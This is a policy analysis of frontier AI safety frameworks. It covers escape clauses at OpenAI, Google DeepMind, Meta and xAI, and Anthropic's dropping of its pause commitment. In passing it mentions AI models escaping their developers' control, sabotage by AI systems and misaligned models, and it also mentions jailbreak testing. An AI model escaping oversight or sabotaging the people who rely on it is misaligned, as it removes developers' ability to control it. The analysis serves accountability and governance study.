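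There are reasonable arguments for leaving the final decision with the chief executive. It makes one person clearly responsible. A safety panel with a veto might also block useful models, because it would be blamed if a model it approved caused a disaster but get no credit if one led to a cure. Acting without the panel could also be faster in an emergency, since OpenAI's leadership would not have to wait for the advisory group to meet before shutting a model down.

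That last argument supports only the power of OpenAI's leadership to halt a model on its own. A company could give its chief executive that power and still require the advisory group's agreement to release a model. The Future of Life Institute recommended removing leadership's ability to override the group. This might not achieve much on its own, because leadership appoints the group's members and could replace an uncooperative one within a year. The board would probably have to appoint them instead.

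Under its 30-minute rule for security alerts, OpenAI gives its safety, security and research teams the authority to pause a task and names nobody above them who has to agree. Pausing one task disrupts the company much less than postponing a launch, so this isn't strong evidence of how OpenAI would handle a decision to delay one. It does suggest that a clear trigger makes it easier to delegate the power to stop.

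Employees can also put pressure on a company if they know what has happened. OpenAI lets its employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits on highly sensitive information. An employee could learn this way that leadership had released a model against the group's advice, and object internally. Meta is developing a confidential channel for reporting breaches of its framework, with protection against retaliation. Every report will go to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the last two are the people whose decisions an employee would most likely be reporting.

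## Which clauses let a company go ahead anyway?

Reviewers have found four main ways a company can go ahead with a model that its framework seems to block. It can write that it "may" act, which leaves it free not to. It can relax its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. It can discount dangers that other tools already pose, or decide that a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

| Escape route | Example | What the company can do |
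|---|---|---|
| Discretionary language | xAI, August 2025: "we may notify" law enforcement | Decide not to notify them |
| Competitor clause | OpenAI, April 2025: "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Require less of itself when a rival has weaker safeguards |
| Test of unique or marginal risk | Meta, February 2025: "uniquely enable" | Give a dangerous model a lower rating if another model offers the same help |
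| Weighing benefits | Google DeepMind, April 2026: "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks" | Accept weaker security than it recommends |

Some of these clauses conflict with the Seoul pledge, which makes no exception for rivals or benefits. Others are compatible with the pledge but stop outsiders from checking whether a company has kept it.

### How promises became options

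xAI gave itself more discretion between the February 2025 draft of its framework and the final version in August. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" throughout. In the draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but in the final version it only "may" do so. Similarly, if a dangerous system is already running, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

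xAI also retreated on outside testing. In the draft, it committed to having external red teams (experts who attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses) test its safeguards. In the final version, it says that it may give such teams, or government agencies, unredacted copies of its publications. Reading about a safeguard is no substitute for trying to break it, and xAI doesn't firmly promise even the reading.

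Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, auditing, escalation and information sharing. The firmer promises in the draft weren't binding, but whoever at the company wrote them presumably thought they were workable.

Google DeepMind made a similar change to its promise to update its safety cases. In version 2.0 of its framework, it wrote that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The company also removed a list of the evidence this monitoring would use, such as attempts at misuse and continued testing of the safeguards.

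Under the old wording, an outsider who learned that Google DeepMind had never revised a safety case could say the company had broken its word. The company can now answer that nobody deemed a revision necessary. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down for weakening the wording, but still gave it 75% for monitoring whether safeguards keep working. That was the highest score of the twelve companies, because no other company was as explicit.

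A company can keep its flexibility without using the word "may". For example, it could promise to revise a safety case within a month of any confirmed misuse. The company would not have to act until misuse was confirmed, and outsiders could then check whether it had.

### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined how much of OpenAI's 2025 framework holds if readers take its wording strictly. Their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, states their conclusion. They used a method based on *affordance theory*, which began in psychology as the study of what an object makes possible for its user.

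The method sorts an object's effects by strength, according to whether it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or simply allows an action. A speed bump counts as a request to slow down, because drivers can still go over it fast, while a locked gate counts as a refusal of entry. Coggins and colleagues applied the method to the framework's provisions for three groups: OpenAI's leadership, its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared the risks that OpenAI tracks with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature.

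They reached three main results:

- The framework requests evaluation of some risks in three of the 24 categories, and demands evaluation of none.
- It encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "Medium" capability for severe harm.
- It allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous models, especially if competitors do so.

The one provision found to be strong enough to count as a refusal works against caution, because it prevents the advisory group from blocking a decision by leadership.

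The first result is less damning than it sounds. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework demands nothing partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No voluntary policy could demand anything by that standard, so the finding doesn't distinguish OpenAI from a company with firmer promises. They also analysed only OpenAI's framework. Many of the 21 remaining categories, such as unfair discrimination and environmental harm, are outside the purpose of a framework for severe risks, and OpenAI tests for some of them elsewhere.

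The second result depends on a questionable inference. OpenAI said it removed the labels "low" and "medium" because those levels had played no operational part in its work. Removing them leaves the company free to deploy models at those levels, which in the researchers' terms is closer to allowing deployment than to encouraging it.

The third result is the most important, and it withstands scrutiny better. Coggins and colleagues' tables of provisions leave out OpenAI's promises to withhold any model that lacks sufficient safeguards and to halt development at the Critical level, both of which are worded more firmly than "may". But leadership can accept the remaining risk and overrule the advisory group, so outsiders can't treat either promise as a guarantee. OpenAI may still follow its framework, even though nothing forces it to.

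### What happens when a competitor goes first?

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks, and at least six of them compared risk with competitors' models in some way. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic gave a detailed reason for the comparison. Anthropic's clause dated from October 2024.

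The reasoning is that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model may not make anyone much safer. They still cost money and may annoy legitimate users.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is more restrictive than this summary suggests. Before lowering the safeguards it requires, OpenAI must:

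- "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability, without comparable safeguards;
- assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- publicly acknowledge the change; and
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

If OpenAI follows the last two conditions, the public will at least learn that it has used the clause. The first two depend on OpenAI's judgment, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would confirm what a rival has done. The clause covers models that a rival has built but not released, and other companies can know little about how the rival protects them.

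If a rival had a Critical model with weaker safeguards, the clause could also let OpenAI lower the standard its own model has to meet and end a halt in development sooner. The clause was still part of OpenAI's approach in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The rewrite under way in August could change the clause.

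Williams and colleagues point out that a company can use such a clause safely only if it correctly judges that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. Companies find even the first judgment difficult for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections while it was still determining whether the model had definitively crossed the threshold that required them.

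Mistakes about a rival are also more likely to loosen safeguards than to tighten them. A company that overestimates how capable a rival's model is, or doesn't know about one of the rival's safeguards, is allowed to relax its own. It also has a commercial incentive to make these mistakes. Companies have sometimes evaluated each other's models, which could reduce such mistakes, but they keep some safeguards secret for security and competitive reasons.

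**Google DeepMind.** In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it might follow the framework only if other developers "adopt similar protocols". The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the leading developers' industry body, includes this wording. The first version, from 2024, didn't compare Google DeepMind's risks with competitors'. Stelling and colleagues treat such comparisons as new in version 3.0, but version 2.0 already had one.

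Google DeepMind removed the sentence in version 3.0 and loosened a more specific clause about protecting model weights. Under version 2.0, the company could lower its security if its model was not meaningfully different from widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.0 dropped the condition about severe risks and required only that the other models be publicly available and have weaker security, so other companies' poor security could justify Google DeepMind lowering its own.

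Under the current version, 3.1, Google DeepMind can find its security adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it also considers what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

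Neither provision includes OpenAI's conditions, so Google DeepMind doesn't have to announce that it has relied on a competitor's weaker safeguards, or keep its own safeguards stronger than that competitor's. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found the new version of the framework better overall but still dependent on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

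Google DeepMind defends the approach by arguing that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This argument is most convincing for security, since excellent security at one company achieves little if thieves can easily steal an equally capable model from another. But it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others to adopt safeguards first.

**Meta.** Meta compares risks at an earlier stage, when it decides how dangerous a model is. In its 2025 framework, a model was critical only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could guide an attack, and either would be enough. Attackers without one model could use the other, so if both companies applied Meta's test, neither model would be critical.

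Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together.

Meta's April 2026 revision reduced this problem by allowing a model to be rated critical for the dangers of continuing to develop it as well. But Meta kept "uniquely enable" as its test for the risks of release. Since Meta restricts the release of high-risk models too, the test mainly affects whether it stops developing a model. A rival's release could still lower the rating of a model that had not changed.

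Microsoft and Amazon measure how much a model adds to the tools people already have. Microsoft's comparison explicitly includes models whose weights anyone can download, and Amazon's probably could. As those models improve, a new model has to be more capable to cross the threshold, so the standard can loosen without either company deciding to loosen it.

### How can total risk rise if every company keeps its rule?

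Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which these comparisons could erode safety. In a "boiling frog" process, companies make many small increases that nobody notices. In a "race to the bottom", one careless company triggers a sudden drop in everybody's standards.

Here is an example of the slow process, with invented numbers. Five companies each have a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. They all follow a rule that a new model may be at most 10% riskier than the most recent comparable release. They take turns replacing their models, and each new model is as risky as the rule allows.

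| Company | Starting risk, per 10,000 | After its first release | After its second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.95 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.14 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.46 | 2.36 |
| E | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| Total | 5.00 | 6.71 | 10.81 |

After ten releases, the total risk has more than doubled, because the limit has risen by 10% ten times (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). Every company can truthfully say that it stayed within 10% of the current norm. If the companies measured the 10% from the average of all five models, the total would still rise, but more slowly, reaching about 5.8 instead of 6.7 after the first five releases.

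OpenAI's clause would prevent this process, because OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. But the clause would still allow the race to the bottom. Suppose the five companies are still at 1 in 10,000 each when a careless newcomer releases a model with a risk of 3 in 10,000, bringing the total to 8 in 10,000. If the five then relax their safeguards until each is at 2.9 in 10,000, they are all still safer than the newcomer, but the total rises to 17.5 in 10,000.

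OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, might also prevent this, depending on what counts as meaningful. The first company to relax would raise the total from 8 to 9.9, or 24%, while the last would raise it from 15.6 to 17.5, or 12%. The same step is a smaller percentage increase each time because the earlier companies have already raised the overall risk.

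These examples add the companies' risks together, which is roughly right for loss of control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make each other worse, for example by exchanging code.

Adding the risks is less accurate for misuse, because an attacker who already has one unprotected model may gain nothing from a second. But the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the first model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing by combining the two. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and 70 of them would find and use the newcomer's unprotected model. If a better-known company then drops its safeguards, the other 30 get help too, which raises the number of people helped by 43%.

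Comparing risks in this way is unusual in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare risks, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The AI companies' clauses instead let companies cite a newcomer's poor safety standard as a reason to lower their own.

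### Can a company weigh benefits against a catastrophe?

Google DeepMind can accept security below its recommended level if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks. It also writes that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Under its 2025 framework, Meta was to consider benefits when deciding how to release models below the critical threshold.

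Weighing benefits against risks is defensible in principle. Societies accept road deaths because people want to travel, and a model that speeds up drug discovery might save many lives. A rule based only on risks could also keep defensive tools from the people who need them.

These clauses let the company weigh the benefits against the harms, which is a problem because it receives much of the benefit as revenue and reputation, while the public bears most of the harm. The company can also estimate sales much more easily than the chance of a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum says that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse" and input from many groups, but the clauses don't require a company to consult anybody.

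If Meta decides that a model's benefits justify releasing it with lighter safeguards, other companies will then measure their own risk against a market that includes that model. That could give a competitor a reason to lower its safeguards, even if its own model brought no such benefit.

### Do the clauses break the Seoul pledge?

The Seoul pledge rules out developing or deploying a model whose risk stays above the company's thresholds, with no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the text doesn't specify whether they refer to total or marginal risk.

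OpenAI's competitor clause conflicts with the most natural reading of the pledge. Suppose OpenAI has decided that a model's risk is intolerable without a certain level of protection, and a rival then releases a similar model with less protection. The clause now allows OpenAI to release its own model with weaker safeguards, even though that model is as dangerous as before. The rival's release has changed only how much good OpenAI's caution can do.

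OpenAI could reply that its threshold always referred to the risk its model adds to the world. That would remove the contradiction, but it fits poorly with the rest of the framework. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI would be comparing a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether it is dangerous, but using a baseline that changes over time to decide whether it is safe enough to release.

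Google DeepMind's clauses conflict with the pledge in a similar way, and its provision on benefits adds another conflict. The Seoul text describes the thresholds as the points at which risks would be "intolerable". If a company can accept a risk above that point because the benefits are large, it isn't treating the risk as intolerable. But Google DeepMind has never published a figure for the risk it accepts, so it can say that a competitor's safeguards or a model's benefits are part of how it decides what is tolerable. An outsider could object to that reasoning but couldn't prove that the company had broken the pledge.

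Meta's test is consistent with the pledge because it affects where Meta sets its threshold, which the pledge leaves to the companies. But the test reduces the number of models the pledge covers. It is also very hard to check, since nobody can observe whether an attack would have happened without a particular model. The same applies to Microsoft's and Amazon's comparisons with existing tools.

Discretionary language is also compatible with the pledge. A company that says it "may" shut down a dangerous system is free to do so, and xAI's signature on the Seoul commitments stands regardless of its framework's wording. But such wording leaves outsiders unable to say in advance what xAI will do, or afterwards that it should have acted differently. Google DeepMind's revision of its safety-case promise has the same effect.

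### How did reviewers mark the clauses down?

None of the main reviews grades escape clauses separately. The Midas Project published its grades two months before OpenAI added its competitor clause, and its main complaint about the frameworks' wording was that the thresholds were vague.

Besides marking down discretionary language, Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind only 10% for how well it described its risk tolerance, partly because of its comparisons with competitors. OpenAI and Meta each received 25% for how well they showed that their thresholds and safeguards would keep risk within their tolerance. The reviewers objected that clauses like OpenAI's tie safety to industry practice rather than to an absolute level of risk. Each clause affects only a few of the 65 criteria, so even a serious one lowers a company's overall score only slightly.

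In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's review panel called the weaker pause pledges, some of which depend on what competitors do, a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's grade nevertheless stayed at C+, though the grade covers its whole framework, not just its pause pledges.

### The case for leaving room

The Frontier Model Forum replies that fixed thresholds penalise careful companies. If a developer sets its standard in 2023 and never changes it, the standard "could handicap development" when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum also doubts that companies could sustain fixed standards without industry-wide or international ones. It points out that dangers change for reasons unrelated to AI, so an old baseline may no longer match current conditions.

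The Forum has an interest in this argument, because its members at the time of the report were the same six companies that Williams and colleagues found comparing their risks with competitors'. But the Forum also warns of the main danger, which is that comparisons with the current market can lead to "risk creep", in which small increases compound, and that irresponsible developers can shift the baseline for everybody.

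Its argument about competition is partly right. A careful company that stops while others continue may lose customers, staff and influence without making the public much safer. Williams and colleagues note that strict safeguards can also help a company by attracting customers who value trust and preparing it for future regulation. It is hard to know which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on how long the company stops.

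A separate argument for flexibility is that companies in a young field may need to revise their methods as they learn. Stelling and colleagues also mention the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a finding of danger automatically triggered an expensive halt, the people assessing a model would have a reason to avoid that finding. They might describe the danger more honestly if the response were more flexible.

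How convincing this is depends on what the frameworks are for. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between helping a company learn and letting outsiders hold it to account. Discretionary language does little harm to learning, because staff can see how their colleagues use the discretion. It does much more harm to accountability, which matters here because the Seoul signatories made their promises to the public.

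The need to learn also explains some clauses better than others. A company might need to replace a safeguard that doesn't work, or raise a threshold after better tests show that a capability is harmless. In both cases, it has learned something about its own model. It learns nothing about its own model when a rival releases one without safeguards, so companies need a different justification for competitor clauses. Their justification is that a company acting alone can achieve only a limited amount.

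The Forum suggests a compromise in which each developer could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current norm, and share enough information for the others to know what that norm is. In the five-company example, this would have stopped Company A from making the first 10% increase, so the total would have stayed at 5 in 10,000. It would not solve the problem of the careless newcomer unless the companies agreed to exclude that newcomer when calculating the norm. Under the compromise, companies would also have to reveal, at least to one another, safeguards that they now often keep to themselves.

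## Why did Anthropic drop its pause commitment, and how did reviewers judge it?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training and releasing models if its safeguards fell behind. Its two main reasons were that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead, and that the prospect of a damaging pause gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had become dangerous. Both arguments have some merit, but neither justifies everything Anthropic removed.

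### How the exception grew

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It promised to pause if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, except in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes Anthropic's example of such an emergency, in which a "clearly bad actor" is scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, and AI would be useful in stopping it.

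Version 2.0, in October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

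Other revisions loosened the conditions around the promise. Anthropic extended the interval between model tests from three months to six, unless a large increase in effective computing power came first. In March 2025, it stopped promising to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that weapon-makers were more likely to get help through a jailbreak than through theft. That may well be right, but when a company narrows a standard just as it has to meet it, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the company is fixing the standard or making it easier to meet.

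### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. The table summarises both for the four kinds of capability it covers.

| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do on its own | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, such as filters, access controls and rewards for finding jailbreaks | A strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing it makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
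| Helping expert teams make novel weapons | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
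| Automated research, above all into AI | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, company insiders and the AI systems themselves |

The third column lists many of the measures that the old policy implied Anthropic would take alone. The company now writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protections. It gave up promises about protections it had not yet built, including security against theft by states. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why.

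Anthropic added two kinds of public document. One, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, lists goals for security, alignment and other work, which are explicitly "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it can't reach it.

The company has met some of these goals. By April 2026, it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention, both of which seem fairly easy. A harder goal was to find jailbreaks more effectively than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this as completed on 6 October, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. This is a meaningful result measured against a real benchmark, although Anthropic designed the test and assessed the result itself.

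The other new documents are *Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify it. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but wants to continue partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must describe how it compares with those rivals, what good it would do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

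If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board must approve the report, and so must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Under the old policy, an unacceptable risk was a reason to stop unless the competitor exception applied, but Anthropic can now continue if it explains its decision and, in some cases, gets further approval.

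### When must Anthropic still delay a model?

The policy's only two explicit promises to delay are in an appendix. Both apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, such a model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or is about to have, such a model can make that argument. It must then match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction before continuing.

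| Anthropic's competitors | Must Anthropic delay a highly capable model that isn't safe enough? |
|---|---|
| None is close | Yes, while its significant lead lasts |
| Some are close, and all can show that they have contained the risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| Some are close, and one cannot show this | No |
| Anthropic can't tell which case applies | It uses its "best judgment" |

A single careless competitor therefore frees Anthropic from both promises. A third provision commits Anthropic to a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but doesn't necessarily require it to delay anything.

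The appendix also doesn't cover weapons. If a model could help novices make a biological weapon but couldn't automate research, neither promise would apply. Anthropic's separate commitment to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 would still apply, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet that commitment.

The appendix may already matter, because it covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and the company declared its automated research threshold met in November 2026. But it would be hard to find clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that all competitors have the risk under control.

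### What changed after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), dated 2 April, reworded the automated research threshold and added to the appendix that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. Anthropic described the addition as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause, but so is every company, including those with no framework.

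Version 3.2 did more to strengthen outside checks. Previously, Anthropic needed an external review only if a Risk Report covered a highly capable model and had significant redactions. Since 29 April, the Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The May revision, version 3.3, mostly concerned the threshold for novel weapons and when to publish updates about individual models.

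In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in the public reports, but it also reduced the number of employees entitled to see the unredacted versions. It now promises those to at least 200 people instead of all staff with regular clearance, who get a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. The change is a reasonable security measure, but it weakens a check Anthropic had pointed to, in which many employees could compare the full report with the public one and object if the redactions hid too much.

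Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 as current. By then, the company's practice had gone further than its policy. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) described a new 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a frontier model to improve future ones.

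### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stops to improve its safeguards and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

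To test the argument with invented numbers, suppose Anthropic has two rivals, each with a 2 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If Anthropic pauses, its own risk falls to zero, but the rivals may become more dangerous without its research and example.

| Anthropic's own risk, per 1,000 | Total if it continues | Total if it pauses and its rivals don't change | Rise in the rivals' risk that would cancel the benefit |
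|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 50% |

The argument works best for a developer whose own models are fairly safe, because pausing them gains little. But the old promise applied when Anthropic could not keep its models' risk acceptable, which is when a pause gains the most. To justify continuing in the bottom row's scenario, Anthropic would have to believe that its pause would make its rivals 50% more dangerous.

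The table covers a single year and leaves out what Anthropic probably worries about most. A company that falls behind now may have no influence over the much more powerful models of two years later, so a pause could do more harm than the table shows. But a leader's pause might also lower the risk from its rivals, if it gave them less reason to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

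One reader of Anthropic's explanation objected that a company becomes less careful when it matches a reckless rival's pace with safeguards it considers inadequate, so it can't keep citing its carefulness as the reason it must stay in front. The objection doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, since the company could still be the safer of the two, but the argument gets weaker each time Anthropic relies on it.

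The argument also applies more to halting training than to delaying a release, which sets a company back much less. Anthropic could have kept a firm promise not to sell a model with inadequate safeguards, and reserved the flexibility for research and training. It would have lost revenue and some of its ability to pay for later models, but not the technical lead that its argument mostly concerns.

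The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic needed more than its existing exception, which since 2024 had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors were careless, whereas under the new policy it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors are careful or far behind.

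Anthropic warns in the appendix that "in many cases" it won't have enough information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. In those cases it is likely to fall back on its default, which it has moved from caution towards continuing. This change would matter less if Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing.

### Do costly thresholds make a company less honest?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave his own account of the reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He is not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and has disclosed a financial interest in the company, but his account is more candid than the policy.

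Karnofsky's first objection to the old policy concerned security. People understood the higher safety levels to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it would amount to a pause. He thought either would be a bad idea for Anthropic.

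The people assessing a model would have known all this, which gave them a reason to avoid concluding that it had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky thought the requirements were harming both the company's risk assessments and its ability to plan realistically.

Events in February 2026 suggest that the pressure was real. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of research. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its newer models before it was required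 to, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work. But an outsider could reasonably be suspicious of a company that dropped a threshold soon after struggling to show that its model was below it.

There is some evidence on the other side, since Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 protections before it knew whether the model needed them. Those protections were expensive and sometimes annoyed customers, but they were achievable. The incentive to deny a danger seems to become serious when the required response is nearly impossible.

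Anthropic's November 2026 declaration also fits Karnofsky's theory, though it is only one case. Anthropic might have been far less willing to make the declaration if it had required a pause.

The incentive Karnofsky describes arises because the same company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and bears the consequence. Even if that incentive is as strong as he believes, Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let an independent body decide. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to review its Risk Reports, and that would have been a bigger problem for a reviewer with power over launches. In the longer run, though, it recommends almost the same arrangement, with third parties judging developers' safety arguments.

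Karnofsky also argues that a policy works best when it sets an "ambitious but achievable" target. His main example is resistance to jailbreaks. Filters had to work in every product, partners who sold the models had to use the same filters, and someone had to decide on customers' requests for exemptions. He believes Anthropic would not have coordinated this without the policy. He thinks the results for security were more mixed, because staff were unsure what the standard required and put a lot of effort into a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems.

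This is useful evidence about how to get a large company to do difficult work. But the safeguards a company can achieve may not be adequate for how dangerous its model is. Halt commitments exist for that situation, and a policy built on achievable targets gives the company no reason to stop when it arises.

His remaining argument is that no single line separates safe models from dangerous ones. More than nine months after Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was either low or high. A rule requiring a years-long pause at an uncertain point is hard to defend to customers, or to governments that a company hopes will stop its rivals too. This is probably the best reason for replacing a fixed trigger with an overall argument about risk, but it leaves open what the company should do when it can't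 make that argument.

### Was the original promise ever binding?

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, which warned that the company might abandon key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He says that the people who designed these policies in 2023 never had a voluntary pause as a core goal, and that they wanted to push companies to prepare, test practices that regulators could adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

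One reader replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way, and that they should hold it accountable. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but anyone could read the executive summary, which included a "public commitment not to train or deploy" without mentioning the exception.

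The exception was also narrower than this defence suggests. It applied when a particular rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and it came with a promise to press the US government to act. METR's original proposal for such clauses, which Karnofsky quotes, went further in calling for a company that used one to be explicit with its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now considers some of that language too strong.

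Anthropic rewrote the policy in February rather than announce that it was using the exception, so it never had to identify the rival or declare its own models unsafe. Readers who knew about the footnote could have expected Anthropic to lower its safeguards in a race with a careless competitor, but they had little reason to expect it to withdraw the promise before the race reached that point.

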